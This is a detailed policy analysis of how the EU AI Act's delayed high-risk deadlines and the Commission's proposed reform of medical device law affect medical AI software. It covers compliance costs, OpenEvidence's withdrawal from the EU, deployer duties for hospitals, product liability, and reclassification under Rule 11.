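The figures that industry groups quoted in March, such as the Commission's estimate of up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year after that, do not fill this gap. There are several reasons not to read these as the extra cost of the AI Act for a device maker:

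- They are not specific to medical devices. The X-ray company already has a quality system, a risk file and a notified body. If an estimate includes setting these up from nothing, it overstates what the company still has to spend.
- The Commission's figures are upper limits, not averages.
- High-risk duties have not started, so the figures are predictions, not records of what companies have paid.
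- They do not separate duplicated work from new work. Writing a second description of the same quality procedures is duplication, but finding out where 200,000 training images came from is not.

The true cost could also be higher for some companies, such as one that had to retrain its model on new images.

Even so, the Commission's upper figures can help compare the deal's measures. For a device that was on sale before August 2027 and would have had to comply from then on, a one-year delay saves one annual payment of €150,000. It also defers the initial €319,000 by a year, which is worth about €24,000 at an interest rate of 8%. The table compares these savings with those from a hypothetical future Commission act that removes a tenth of all the costs, and with the value of the grace period from August 2028. It ignores interest on the annual payments.

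| Measure | Saving on these assumptions |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About €174,000, once |
| Commission act that removes a tenth of the costs | About €32,000 at first, then €15,000 a year |
| Grace period that ends in August 2030 because public hospitals use the device | About €346,000 |
| Grace period for a device intended only for private hospitals | €319,000, then €150,000 a year while the design stays the same |

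On these numbers, the act would take more than nine years to save as much as the delay does, so postponing a deadline is worth more than the headline implies. The grace period is worth even more, and it is more than a deadline because it can last as long as the design does. The deal could therefore remove a lot of bureaucracy for a company that sells its product early and changes it little.

However, the company saves money because nobody checks its product against the AI Act, not because the check has become more efficient. A company that launches its first product in August 2028 gets none of these savings from the delay or the grace period, because it has to comply from the first day, as it would have under the original dates. For such a company, it is fair to say that the deal cut deadlines but not bureaucracy. The extra year is useful mainly if standards and notified bodies are ready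 sooner than they would otherwise have been.

### Did the AI Act drive OpenEvidence out of Europe?

Before the deal, people in the industry predicted that the AI Act would drive medical products out of the EU. In May 2024, the lawyer Erik Vollebregt expected it to worsen the flight of devices, according to *AI Act expected to further exacerbate device flight from EU* (McCarty, 2024). The word "further" suggests that the concern about companies leaving predates the Act. In November 2025, panellists in Rotterdam said that the Act could keep some developers out of the EU, according to *Experts look for relief from EU AI Act for medtech industry* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

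The most prominent case since then is OpenEvidence, an American service that answers doctors' clinical questions using medical literature. The company withdrew it from the EU and the UK at the end of April 2026, about a week before the deal. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* reports the company's claim that 40% of US doctors use the service on an average day, and gives the company's valuation as $12 billion.

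ICT&health calls this one of the AI Act's "first casualties". It writes that the Act classifies such a system as high-risk and that the company says it cannot realistically meet the obligations. The company's own notice, reproduced in HLRNet's *OpenEvidence*, is vaguer. In it, the company blames "mounting regulatory uncertainty" about AI systems in the EU and the UK, "including, among other rules, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act", but does not describe OpenEvidence as high-risk or claim that compliance is impossible.

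The high-risk duties cannot have been the direct cause, because none of them applied in April 2026. The duties for listed uses were due to start that August, but answering doctors' questions is not in itself a listed use. If OpenEvidence was a medical device that needed a notified body, its high-risk duties were due to start in August 2027. The parts of the Act already in force, such as the bans, the AI literacy duty and the rules for general-purpose models, were much lighter for a service of this kind.

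OpenEvidence may have left in anticipation of the high-risk duties. A business that expects to become illegal or expensive to run in a year might not want to build up European customers in the meantime. The deal then moved the date for devices to August 2028, but OpenEvidence was still unavailable in mid-2026, according to iatroX's *Tandem CDS vs OpenEvidence* (2026), a comparison on a competing vendor's site. Landi's *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI* (2026) reported that the company announced an expansion into low- and middle-income countries in Africa and Asia in September.

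The company's withdrawal from the UK, which is outside the EU, is the best reason to doubt that the AI Act was the main cause. Telehealth and Telecare Aware suggests that British guidance has been similar. That is possible, but Craven (2026) reports in *Recon* that British recommendations on regulating medical AI came out only in September, so in April the company could only guess at them.

Device law, by contrast, already applied in both the EU and the UK. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), explains that the UK regulates medical AI as medical software under rules from 2002. As in the EU, a core question is the product's intended purpose.

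OpenEvidence's terms of use say that it does not offer medical advice, diagnosis or treatment, but under the MDR a company's sales material also counts in deciding whether its product is a medical device. A tool that only finds and summarises papers on kidney disease might not be a device. If the company promoted it for choosing a drug dose for a particular patient with kidney disease, Rule 11 would probably put it in Class IIa or higher, and it would need a notified body's certificate before going on sale, whatever happened to the AI Act. The company has not said that this was the problem, but "regulatory uncertainty" would describe it well.

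OpenEvidence may also have had commercial reasons. According to iatroX, it relies heavily on American guidelines, has checked doctors' identities through a US registration number, and earns its money from drug and device advertising. If so, European users may have brought it legal risk but little income.

Some rivals made a different choice. Vera Health (2026) advertises its service as available in the EU and the UK, and iatroX describes Tandem, another competitor, as designed for European and British clinics. These are vendors' claims and do not show that either product has every approval it needs. But they make it harder to argue that the AI Act had already closed the European market to this kind of tool.

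*Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence* (Di Bello and Angioni, 2026) takes a similar view. Written in May and based mostly on second-hand reports, the paper treats OpenEvidence's withdrawal as a sign of "regulatory and commercial friction", not as proof that the AI Act caused it. It also points out that a tool that cites medical papers can still misstate their findings, and that doctors may trust the tool more because of the citations. The withdrawal is a loss for European doctors, but OpenEvidence's popularity in the United States therefore does not show how large a loss.

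Device law and worry about future rules explain OpenEvidence's withdrawal better than the AI Act's duties do. The Act probably contributed to that worry, since the company named it, but this doesn't mean that repealing the Act would bring OpenEvidence back.

### ChatGPT for Clinicians and AI scribes

ICT&health also names ChatGPT for Clinicians among the affected products, but does not explain how the Act affected it. Telehealth and Telecare Aware reported the product's launch in the same news round-up as OpenEvidence's withdrawal. It was therefore very new at the time, and American companies often launch at home first. If OpenAI did hold it back from Europe for legal reasons, device law is again a likelier reason than the AI Act. The ordinary ChatGPT is available in the EU, even though the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply there. The clinicians' version adds a professional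 medical audience and, depending on how OpenAI markets it, perhaps a medical purpose.

With AI scribes, by contrast, it is the buyers who are hesitating. ICT&health accepts that these tools could count as low-risk administrative software, but says many healthcare providers delay using them to avoid regulatory uncertainty. It gives no numbers and names no hospital, so it is hard to tell how common these delays are.

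A hospital that postpones a simple scribe because of the high-risk rules is probably worrying about duties it will never have. It still has to protect patients' data and check that the notes are correct, but a scribe that only transcribes and summarises is not high-risk, either now or after August 2028. This confusion is a drawback of complicated legislation, and clear final guidelines on classification would reduce it more than another delay would. Hospitals have more reason to be cautious about a scribe that also suggests diagnoses.

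## What does the delay mean for patients and hospitals?

Device law still protects patients during the delay, but the AI-specific rules, such as those on training data and logs, will reach medical devices a year later than planned. Hospitals also get another year before they have duties as deployers of those devices. Studies of products already on the market have found gaps in the evidence, though the AI Act would have closed only some of them. The grace period could be worse for patients than the delay, because software first sold before August 2028 may stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design does not change significantly.

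### Which protections arrive later?

The table lists the main protections for a patient whose chest X-ray goes through the lung cancer software. The IVDR offers protections similar to the MDR's when AI interprets a blood or tissue sample.

| Protection | Law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check of safety and performance before sale | MDR | Already applies |
| Reports to authorities about serious harm | MDR | Already applies |
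| Documented checks of the training data for gaps and bias | AI Act, Article 10 | August 2028 |
| Automatic logs that could help explain a missed tumour | AI Act, Article 12 | August 2028 |
| Hospital staff with the training and authority to oversee the software | AI Act, Article 26 | August 2028 |
| Easier claims against makers of defective software | Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |

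BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), a statement by the European consumer organisation, warns that people may use high-risk systems for "several more years" without the protections expected from August 2026. For medical devices, however, the original date was August 2027, so the delay is one year. An August 2027 start may also have provided little protection. With most standards unfinished and notified bodies still needing a further designation, some manufacturers would probably have held products back, and assessors would have had few finished standards to check the rest against.

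### What do studies of marketed products show?

The MDR requires clinical evidence, but manufacturers do not have to publish most of it, so outside researchers rely on journal articles. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for articles on 173 CE-marked radiology products from 90 vendors. By March 2023, 66% of the products had at least one peer-reviewed article, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only 31% had research that went beyond technical performance and accuracy, such as studies of whether the software changed a diagnosis or a treatment. Of the 421 articles added since the 2020 review, 45% were independent of the vendor and 16% were prospective, meaning the researchers followed new cases instead of reusing old images.

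A product without a published article may still have good evidence in its MDR file, but a hospital comparing two products cannot see that file unless the manufacturer shares it.

The closest match to the X-ray software is a group of 16 products for finding lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on CT scans. All 16 were on sale in Europe at the start of 2025. In *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026) found no peer-reviewed articles on six of them. The other ten had 60 studies between them. Four of these tested the software prospectively, and none measured whether patients lived longer or better. These gaps in the evidence matter most in Germany, where a 2024 regulation makes computer-assisted detection compulsory for every CT scan in lung cancer screening.

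Ten of the 16 products had MDR certificates, seven in Class IIb and three in Class IIa, so the X-ray company's assumed class seems plausible. The other six were on sale under the older directive, two of them in Class I. Some patients therefore did not yet have the protection of the MDR's checks, let alone the AI Act's.

### Would the AI Act have closed these gaps?

The Act would not have made manufacturers publish their evidence. The technical file goes to the notified body and, on request, to authorities, while the Article 13 instructions go to the hospital. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices, so most AI software is exempt. In *EPF’s position on the European Commission’s proposal for regulations to simplify rules* (2026), the European Patients Forum asks for public summaries for every device that has undergone a clinical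 assessment. This would do more to make evidence public than an earlier start for the AI Act.

Even basic facts about a product can be hard for outsiders to obtain. For the 2024 study *How AI should be used in radiology*, researchers asked vendors to submit or confirm the intended use of 203 products, and vendors did not respond for 46 of them. A hospital that buys the software should already have this information, because the MDR requires the instructions to state the intended use.

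The Act also does not require proof that patients do better. It leaves clinical benefit to the MDR's clinical evaluation. If a notified body accepts accuracy as sufficient evidence of benefit, as it may for diagnostic software, Article 15 does not require the company to run a trial that follows patients for years.

The Act would help more with narrow test data. Only 15 of the 60 lung studies used scans from more than one manufacturer's machines, and only four used data from more than one country. A hospital with a different make of scanner cannot tell from most of these studies whether the software will work on it. Articles 10 and 13 would require the company to look for such gaps and warn the hospital about them.

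The delay's clearest drawback comes after a product is sold. Radiology software can lose accuracy on unfamiliar equipment, but neither review measures how often certified products do so in everyday use, and there are too few prospective studies to work it out from the published record. Logs and monitoring by hospitals would help provide this data. Manufacturers must already collect performance data under the MDR, but the AI Act does not oblige hospitals to look for and report a decline until August 2028.

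Stricter rules also have drawbacks for patients. The number of new radiology AI products entering the European market fell from 44 in 2020 to 4 in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues think a saturated market and the MDR's stricter requirements both contributed.

Servy, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026) describe a cancelled trial in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges*. In a pilot with 174 arthritis patients, their software used step counts from activity trackers to recognise flare-ups, with sensitivity and specificity above 94%. They then planned a trial with 800 patients, in which the software would help decide when patients saw a doctor. They cancelled it because of technical difficulties and regulation, as the paperwork had become almost as extensive as that for a CE mark. They blame both the MDR and the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties had not started, so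 the MDR was probably the more immediate obstacle, and delaying those duties would not have removed it.

*From Bench to Bedside*, by the legal scholar Solaiman (2025), argues that the Act's protections have "little relevance to health care" because they address the risks of AI systems and largely ignore patients' rights. This criticism is fair about published evidence and clinical benefit, but it goes too far on training data and monitoring, where the Act would give hospitals information that could prevent a missed diagnosis.

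### What did doctors, patients and consumer groups want?

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, cared more about keeping devices in the AI Act than about the date. Its position is easy to misread because ICT&health's article on the deal discusses a CPME paper about a different proposal. In that paper, *Weakening of GDPR risks confidentiality and patient data* (2026), published on 14 April, CPME objects to changes in data protection law that it fears would make it easier to profile patients and infer their state of health.

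The doctors gave their views on the Omnibus in an earlier paper, CPME's *Proposed amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 21 March. It asks legislators to keep medical devices in Section A, subject to all the high-risk requirements. None of its twelve amendments opposes the later start dates. The one on timing would have required the Commission to write common specifications by 2 December 2027 if standards were late, which might have made the new dates more workable.

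CPME got its main request, along with the stricter "strictly necessary" test for using sensitive data to detect bias. It had less success on AI literacy, where it wanted providers and deployers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Its tone was harsher than the amendments it proposed. In *‘Move fast and break things’ must not endanger patient safety* (2026), CPME's president said the fast-tracked Omnibus threatened to become "reckless and undemocratic deregulation".

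Before the deal, the consumer group BEUC (2026) opposed both the delay and a longer grace period for products already on sale. After the deal, it welcomed the decision to keep medical devices in the Act but worried that the Commission could later limit the Act's requirements (*AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection*, 2026). Neither of BEUC's statements on the final deal estimates how many patients the delay might harm, and the studies of marketed products do not allow such an estimate.

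The European Patients Forum commented on the planned reform of device law, not on the Omnibus dates. It welcomed a single assessment in principle, but feared harm to patients if the AI Act's requirements stopped applying before replacements were ready. It also pointed out that continuous glucose monitors still have accuracy problems, even though legislators adopted the MDR nine years ago and it already applies.

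HOPE (2026), the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation, published a joint letter on 8 April asking legislators to leave Section A intact, although hospitals might have been expected to welcome fewer duties. According to CPME (2026), the same coalition included conformity assessment bodies, which have a commercial interest in the outcome.

### What will hospitals have to do?

Device law mainly regulates manufacturers. National rules on operating medical equipment fill part of the gap, but CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), a joint letter from doctors, hospitals, pharmacists and consumer groups in July, says that deployers' duties have no basis in the EU's device framework. The German Medical Association (2026) wants legislators to copy Article 26 of the AI Act into the MDR if they take devices out of the Act's direct scope.

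The text of European Commission's *Article 26* would require a hospital that uses the X-ray software to do the following:

- follow the instructions for use, for example by not running the software on children's X-rays if it is only for adults
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that the images it feeds into the software suit the software's purpose, as far as it controls them
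- monitor the software, and stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell affected staff and their representatives before introducing the software

These duties start when the providers' duties do, which for medical devices is August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. If the hospital buys a product during the product's grace period, it has none of these duties for that product, though the exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A radiology department could therefore use two similar programs and be legally required to monitor only one.

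Read literally, Article 26(8) of the AI Act could bar public hospitals from using lawful software. It prohibits public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the Act's database, but companies do not have to register medical devices there unless the devices also have a listed use. The sensible reading is that the rule covers only systems that companies have to register, and the Commission could confirm this in its guidelines for deployers.

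### Will patients know that AI was involved?

The AI Act does not generally give patients a right to know that an AI-enabled medical device helped with their diagnosis. The duty to inform people in Article 26(11) covers only systems listed in Annex III that make or help make decisions about people. The European Commission's summary above the article omits this limit, and *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues, 2026) describes the duty as if it covered medical AI in general. From December 2027, a hospital will have to inform patients whom a listed triage system ranks by urgency. It will not have to inform a patient whose X-ray is analysed by diagnostic software, unless the Commission's broad reading of "biometric categorisation" brings such software onto the list.

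The same distinction determines when a deployer needs a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Public bodies and private providers of public services, including most hospitals, must do one before using a system that is high-risk under Article 6(2), the route based on listed uses. They describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm those groups might suffer, and what will happen if things go wrong. Article 27 does not cover devices that are high-risk only through product law.

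Legislators presumably saw the two routes as addressing different problems. The X-ray software could injure a patient by missing a tumour, which is a product safety problem. A triage system decides who gets care first, which raises questions of equal treatment even if it works as intended. The two problems overlap in practice, since software that misses more tumours in women than in men raises both concerns. The hospital may still need to do a data protection impact assessment, and it can use the provider's instructions for this.

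A hospital can voluntarily tell patients that it uses AI, and data protection or national health law may require it to give them some information. It would need to explain to some patients what AI is. Servy and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 778 rheumatology patients in Germany, in which 57.6% welcomed the use of AI for health purposes and 37.9% said they did not know about AI at all.

### Software that hospitals build themselves

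The delay changes little for devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house under Article 5(5) of the MDR. These devices are not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, so patients treated with them would not have gained the high-risk protections even without the delay from 2027 to 2028.

The MDR still requires the hospital to have an appropriate quality management system and to review experience from the device's clinical use, and it bars the hospital from passing the device on to another legal entity. The hospital must also justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital that wanted to build its own program for lung CT scans would have to show this for the 16 commercial ones. It might be able to, since none of them detects cystic lesions or growths inside the airways.

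Servy and colleagues extend the exemption to language models that a hospital runs locally to draft notes or support diagnosis, but this holds only if the hospital meets the MDR's conditions or the model is not a medical device. Running a model on the hospital's own servers is not enough alone. It also does not exempt a model that ranks emergency patients, since that is a listed use.

### What can hospitals require by contract before 2028?

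A hospital does not have to wait for the AI Act to ask for what the Act will require. In a contract for the X-ray software, it could ask for:

- accuracy figures for each main group of patients and make of X-ray machine, with the clinical evidence behind them
- notice before each retrained version, with the results of the old and new versions on the same images
- access to logs for several years, not just the six-month minimum
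- the right to stop using the software without penalty if it performs badly on local patients
- a date by which the software will meet the AI Act's requirements, even if a grace period applies

For products built on another company's general-purpose model, Khan and Saeed also recommend a clause that makes the model supplier's technical documentation a condition of the purchase. The supplier may retrain the model without any action by the hospital or the company that sells the medical software.

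The hospital should also test the software on its own images. At 50 cancers per 10,000 X-rays, 2,000 ordinary X-rays would contain only about ten cancers, so the hospital would have to add known cancer cases to learn much about missed tumours.

Large hospital groups can probably get most of these terms, while a small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Authorities do not enforce private contracts, and a patient usually cannot rely on a clause in the hospital's contract with the manufacturer.

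### Who pays if the software causes harm?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to claim compensation from manufacturers and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Patients claim under that national law and generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

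Suppose a hospital buys the X-ray software in March 2028. In May the software misses a tumour, the radiologist misses it too, and another doctor finds it a year later, when it is harder to treat. The patient must prove that they were harmed, that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. One missed tumour is not enough to prove a defect, because software that finds 90% of tumours will miss one in ten even when it works as promised.

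The directive helps with this problem by letting a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, the court must presume a defect unless the company rebuts the presumption.

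The AI Act's delay weakens the last of these options. In May 2028, the patient could point to a breach of the MDR but not to a failure to carry out the data checks in Article 10, because that article would not yet apply. This could still be true years later if the product remained in its grace period. The patient might also have less evidence to request, since no AI Act rule would have required the software to keep logs.

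Patients are in a weaker legal position with older installations. If the hospital bought its copy before 9 December 2026, the previous directive from 1985 still applies, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers standalone software. A later update that substantially modifies the product can bring it under the new rules, so retraining the software could improve patients' position.

The directive also covers those who develop a product for their own use, so a hospital that builds its own diagnostic software could be liable as its manufacturer. Other claims against hospitals and doctors fall under national law and usually depend on whether they were negligent. Agkatsev and colleagues conclude that physicians remain ultimately responsible for using AI in medicine. A separate proposal on AI liability would have helped people prove fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Until Article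 26 applies, a court judging whether a hospital supervised its software properly will have to rely mainly on the manufacturer's instructions, professional standards and national rules.

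## Will the reform of medical device law end the double regime?

The reform could end the double regime if the Council changes its mind. The Commission wants the AI Act to stop applying directly to medical devices, and on 3 December 2026 Parliament's public health committee approved a version of the reform that keeps most of the Commission's text. The Council refused the same change in the May talks and does not appear to have agreed on a position since. The plan also sets no date by which AI requirements must appear in device law, so devices could leave one set of AI rules well before anyone has written the next.

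### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 1023, is a general overhaul of the MDR and IVDR. Much of it has little to do with AI. For example, it would abolish the five-year limit on certificates and let more manufacturers rely on non-clinical data. The Commission estimates that the measures it could quantify across the whole package, not just those on AI, would save more than €3 billion a year.

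The main change for AI is to move the MDR and IVDR from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. In recital 23, the Commission argues that applying device law and the AI Act in parallel "could lead to overlaps of requirements and stifle innovation".

Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, as the Omnibus amended it, only these provisions apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products:

- Article 6(1), the test for whether a product is high-risk
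- Article 60a, on testing such products in real-world conditions
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws but also cover systems already on the market and the Commission's reviews of the Act

The X-ray software would therefore still be "high-risk", but this classification would have almost no consequences for the company. Articles 9 to 15, on matters such as training data, logs and human oversight, would not apply directly. The rules on quality management and the duties of hospitals as deployers would not apply directly either.

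Read literally, the word "only" in Article 2(2) would also remove the Act's transparency duties for devices that need a notified body, but not for other devices. A Class I symptom-checking chatbot would have to make clear to patients that it is AI, while a riskier Class IIa chatbot would not. Legislators can hardly want that result, and they could prevent it with one sentence in the reform.

### How would AI requirements get into device law?

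The Commission would have three tools for writing AI requirements into device law. The uses in the last column are invented.

| Tool | What it can do | Possible use for the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing act (MDR, Article 5(6)) | Settle how existing safety requirements apply | Confirm that training images must represent the intended patients |
| Delegated act (new Article 5(7)) | Add safety requirements for new risks or technologies | Require automatic logs |
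| Common specifications (Article 9) | Set out technical details of existing requirements | Explain how to test accuracy separately in women and men |

Under a new Article 5(8), the Commission would have to "take into account" the AI Act's main requirements whenever it used one of these tools for high-risk AI. The EU already uses this wording for aircraft. The wording is weak because the Commission could consider a requirement and decide that devices do not need it. It also applies only if the Commission chooses to act, and under recital 23 the Commission "may" use its powers "where needed".

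Hospitals' duties would be especially hard to rebuild through the new delegated acts, which would change the MDR's safety and performance requirements for devices and their manufacturers. A rule that a radiology department must assign trained staff to oversee the software does not fit easily among those requirements. If legislators want to keep that duty, they would do better to write it into the MDR themselves, as German doctors have asked.

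Some parts of the AI Act would remain in another form. The Commission wants notified bodies that assess high-risk AI devices to keep meeting the Act's specific requirements for them. These bodies would therefore still need people who understand machine learning, even though they would check devices against requirements from device law alone. Device authorities would also have to cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the AI Act.

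### Could a gap open?

The proposal's timetable makes a gap likely between devices leaving Section A and new AI requirements applying to them. Devices would leave Section A on the day the reform entered into force, but the Commission's new power to add AI requirements would start only six months later. Parliament and the Council would then have time to object to each delegated act. The proposal shortens that period to two months under the IVDR, and presumably under the MDR too. Even if the Commission adopted an act on the first possible day, the gap would normally last about eight months. In practice it would be longer, because the Commission has to consult experts and manufacturers need time to adapt.

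The Omnibus handles machinery, the one sector that did move to Section B, quite differently.

| | Machinery (Omnibus) | Medical devices (Commission's proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission write AI requirements? | Yes | No |
| When must they apply? | By 2 August 2028 | No deadline |
| Which AI Act rules count? | The main requirements, plus quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports | The main requirements |
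| How closely must the Commission follow them? | It must reflect them | It must take them into account |

The device proposal lacks the machinery safeguard because the Commission wrote the proposal in December 2025, five months before negotiators devised the safeguard. Legislators can still copy it into the device reform. They could also keep devices in Section A until the new requirements apply, which would prevent any gap.

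The MDR would still protect patients during a gap, but not with detailed checks of training data, automatic logs or duties for hospitals. Patients would lose these protections if the gap came after August 2028, when the protections start, or miss out on them if it came earlier.

### A lower class under Rule 11

The Commission also wants to change Rule 11, which sets the risk class of medical software. This could take some products out of the AI Act's high-risk category even if the MDR stayed in Section A. Software that dropped from Class IIa to Class I would no longer need an independent assessment by a notified body under the MDR. Because the AI Act makes that assessment a condition of high-risk status, the software would also avoid the Act's high-risk duties.

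Freyer and colleagues explain that the new version would start from Class I instead of Class IIa. Software would move up depending on how serious the patient's situation is and whether the output "informs" or "drives" clinical management. The Commission lists software among the products that would move to a lower class.

Freyer and colleagues conclude that Class I software would probably remain rare unless legislators clarify the wording. On their reading, software that informs decisions in serious or critical situations would already be in Class IIa, and software used in non-serious situations could be too. Where several parts of the rule fit, the strictest one applies.

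Suppose an app uses machine learning to suggest when people with mild hay fever should take an antihistamine. It supplies information for a treatment decision, so the current Rule 11 points to Class IIa. Under the new wording, its maker could argue for Class I because the app only informs users about a minor condition, but an authority could disagree. As long as the MDR stays in Section A, the app's class determines whether the company faces all the AI Act's high-risk duties or none.

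The maker would also be the first to answer that question, and if it wrongly put its app in Class I, no notified body would correct the mistake before the app went on sale. The Commission proposes a formal procedure for settling classification disputes, with advice from expert panels, but this would help only once someone noticed the mistake.

The X-ray software would stay high-risk under the AI Act with either version of the rule, because Class IIa and Class IIb both require a notified body. If its flags merely inform the radiologist, the software might fall from Class IIb to Class IIa. A notified body could reply that a flag drives the decision to order a CT scan, which might justify a higher class.

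### Retraining and hospital software

Two other proposals matter for AI whatever happens to Annex I. The first would let a manufacturer and its notified body agree in advance on how a device may change. The Commission calls this a predetermined change control plan. The AI Act already allows such plans, but its provision on them would no longer apply directly to devices in Section B. With a plan under the MDR, the X-ray company could still retrain its model twice a year within agreed limits.

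Freyer and colleagues welcome these plans but point out that they cover only changes a company can predict, so they would not cover a model that keeps learning from new patients. US experience also suggests that how much freedom such plans give depends on what the regulator will accept.

The Commission would also relax the rules for devices that hospitals build for themselves. A hospital could pass its software on to another hospital if this served public health or patients' health or safety. If an equivalent product came on the market, the hospital could keep making and using its own for up to ten more years.

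This is a bigger change for software than for most devices, because copying a program costs almost nothing. Freyer and colleagues argue that "patient health" is a weak condition for a transfer, since every medical device is supposed to serve it. They also warn that a commercial developer could supply software for use under a hospital's responsibility and so avoid its own conformity assessment. Such software would not be high-risk under Article 6(1) either. The reform could therefore take some AI outside both sets of checks, even if legislators rejected the move to Section B.

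### Where the reform stands

Parliament and the Council must both approve the reform (European Parliament, 2025). Oliver Schenk, the member responsible for the text in Parliament's public health committee, presented a draft report in the summer of 2026. In *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026), the German pharmaceutical association Pharma Deutschland welcomed many of its changes. According to Freyer and colleagues, the draft would reduce the safety requirements for hospital-built devices and drop the duty to publish a declaration about them. They describe no amendment that would keep the MDR and IVDR in Section A.

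The committee adopted its position on 3 December, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in the German pharmacists' journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the result as largely the Commission's proposal with certain changes. The committee probably kept the move to Section B. The clearest sign is that the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, criticised exemptions from the AI Act in a press release the same day. But a press release is weak evidence of a law's wording, and the committee may have added conditions.

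The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to the Spanish medical publication Redacción Médica (*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). It is likely to support the move, since it asked for the same thing in March. But the vote will only settle Parliament's negotiating position.

The Council is the harder obstacle. In July, the International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026) reported that member states were still examining the proposal. In April they had objected that such a move would in practice exempt whole sectors from the high-risk rules. The proposal does little to answer that objection because it sets no deadline for new requirements. The machinery deal shows that governments can accept a move when the law obliges the Commission to fill the gap in requirements by a fixed date. A similar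 compromise for medical devices seems more likely than the Commission's original text.

Freyer and colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028. Legislators have a reason to aim for 2027, because the transition periods for older devices start to run out on 31 December of that year. Annex I already delayed the Omnibus, and negotiators might drop the AI provisions as the part most likely to keep them from finishing the rest of the device reform on time.

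The reform would have to appear in the Official Journal by 13 July 2028 to enter into force by 2 August, when the high-risk duties start. The new Rule 11, like most of the reform, would apply only six months after entry into force, so the reform would have to be in force by 2 February 2028 to change any product's class before those duties start.

### The case for and against a single pathway

MedTech Europe's *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025) called the reform proposal a "key milestone" on the day it was published. In its detailed position the following May, MedTech Europe (2026) supported the overall direction but asked for targeted amendments. It argued that open-ended certificates, digital procedures and simpler rules on changes would cut red tape without lowering patient safety.

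A single pathway is attractive for AI because the company would have one body of law to satisfy. It could, for example, justify its software's remaining risks once instead of twice. The Commission could also write different requirements for an X-ray program and an infusion pump, whereas the AI Act applies the same article on data to medical devices, lifts and recruitment software. These are good reasons to put AI rules in device law, but much weaker reasons for taking devices out of the AI Act before those rules exist.

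The reform as a whole has broad support. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the proposal by 191 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. But those who support simpler device law do not necessarily support the move in Annex I. The European Commission received 427 submissions before it drafted the proposal. About 61% came from companies and business associations, and one came from a consumer organisation. The Commission also judged an impact assessment unnecessary because it regarded the measures as targeted simplification with no viable alternatives. That reasoning is hard to accept for the move in Annex I, because the Omnibus has since provided an alternative.

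The TÜV-Verband says exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, and that the committee missed a chance to improve safety. Its members include companies that sell such checks, so it has a commercial interest, but it is right that the proposal would reduce their number. Notified bodies could audit a manufacturer every two years instead of every year if there were no safety concerns, replace on-site audits with remote ones, and make unannounced visits only for a specific reason. After certification, they would no longer routinely re-examine technical files.

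These changes would matter more for devices that use machine learning than for most others. A surgical clamp works much the same from year to year, but X-ray software can get worse when a hospital buys new equipment. If the MDR also moved to Section B, notified bodies would lose the access to training and testing data that the AI Act gives them. Combined with lighter audits, the move would mean that they check the software less often and with less information, so approving both would carry more risk than approving either alone.

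Freyer and colleagues take a middle position. They think moving the MDR to Section B could reduce the direct overlap between the two laws, but they recommend neither that move nor the Omnibus's method of limiting individual duties. They find the reform as a whole well targeted but incomplete. Their main criticism is that it does not solve the problems of more advanced AI, such as open-ended learning, AI agents and broad-purpose systems that can take on new tasks. They also point out that many operational details depend on rules that do not exist yet. If the MDR moved to Section B, those rules would determine whether the reform produced a single set of AI requirements or only removed an existing set.

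### The X-ray software under three outcomes

Suppose again that the company wants to launch on 2 August 2028 and has no earlier product on sale. If it allows 18 months for the review, it has to submit its file at the start of 2027, long before it knows what the Council will accept. The table's entry-into-force dates are assumptions, and the last column assumes that the Commission acts on the first possible day.

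| Outcome | Reform in force | AI Act's high-risk duties for the software | Earliest AI requirements under the new power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move adopted before August 2028 | 1 March 2028 | Never start | 1 November 2028 |
| Move adopted later | 1 March 2029 | 2 August 2028 to 28 February 2029 | 1 November 2029 |
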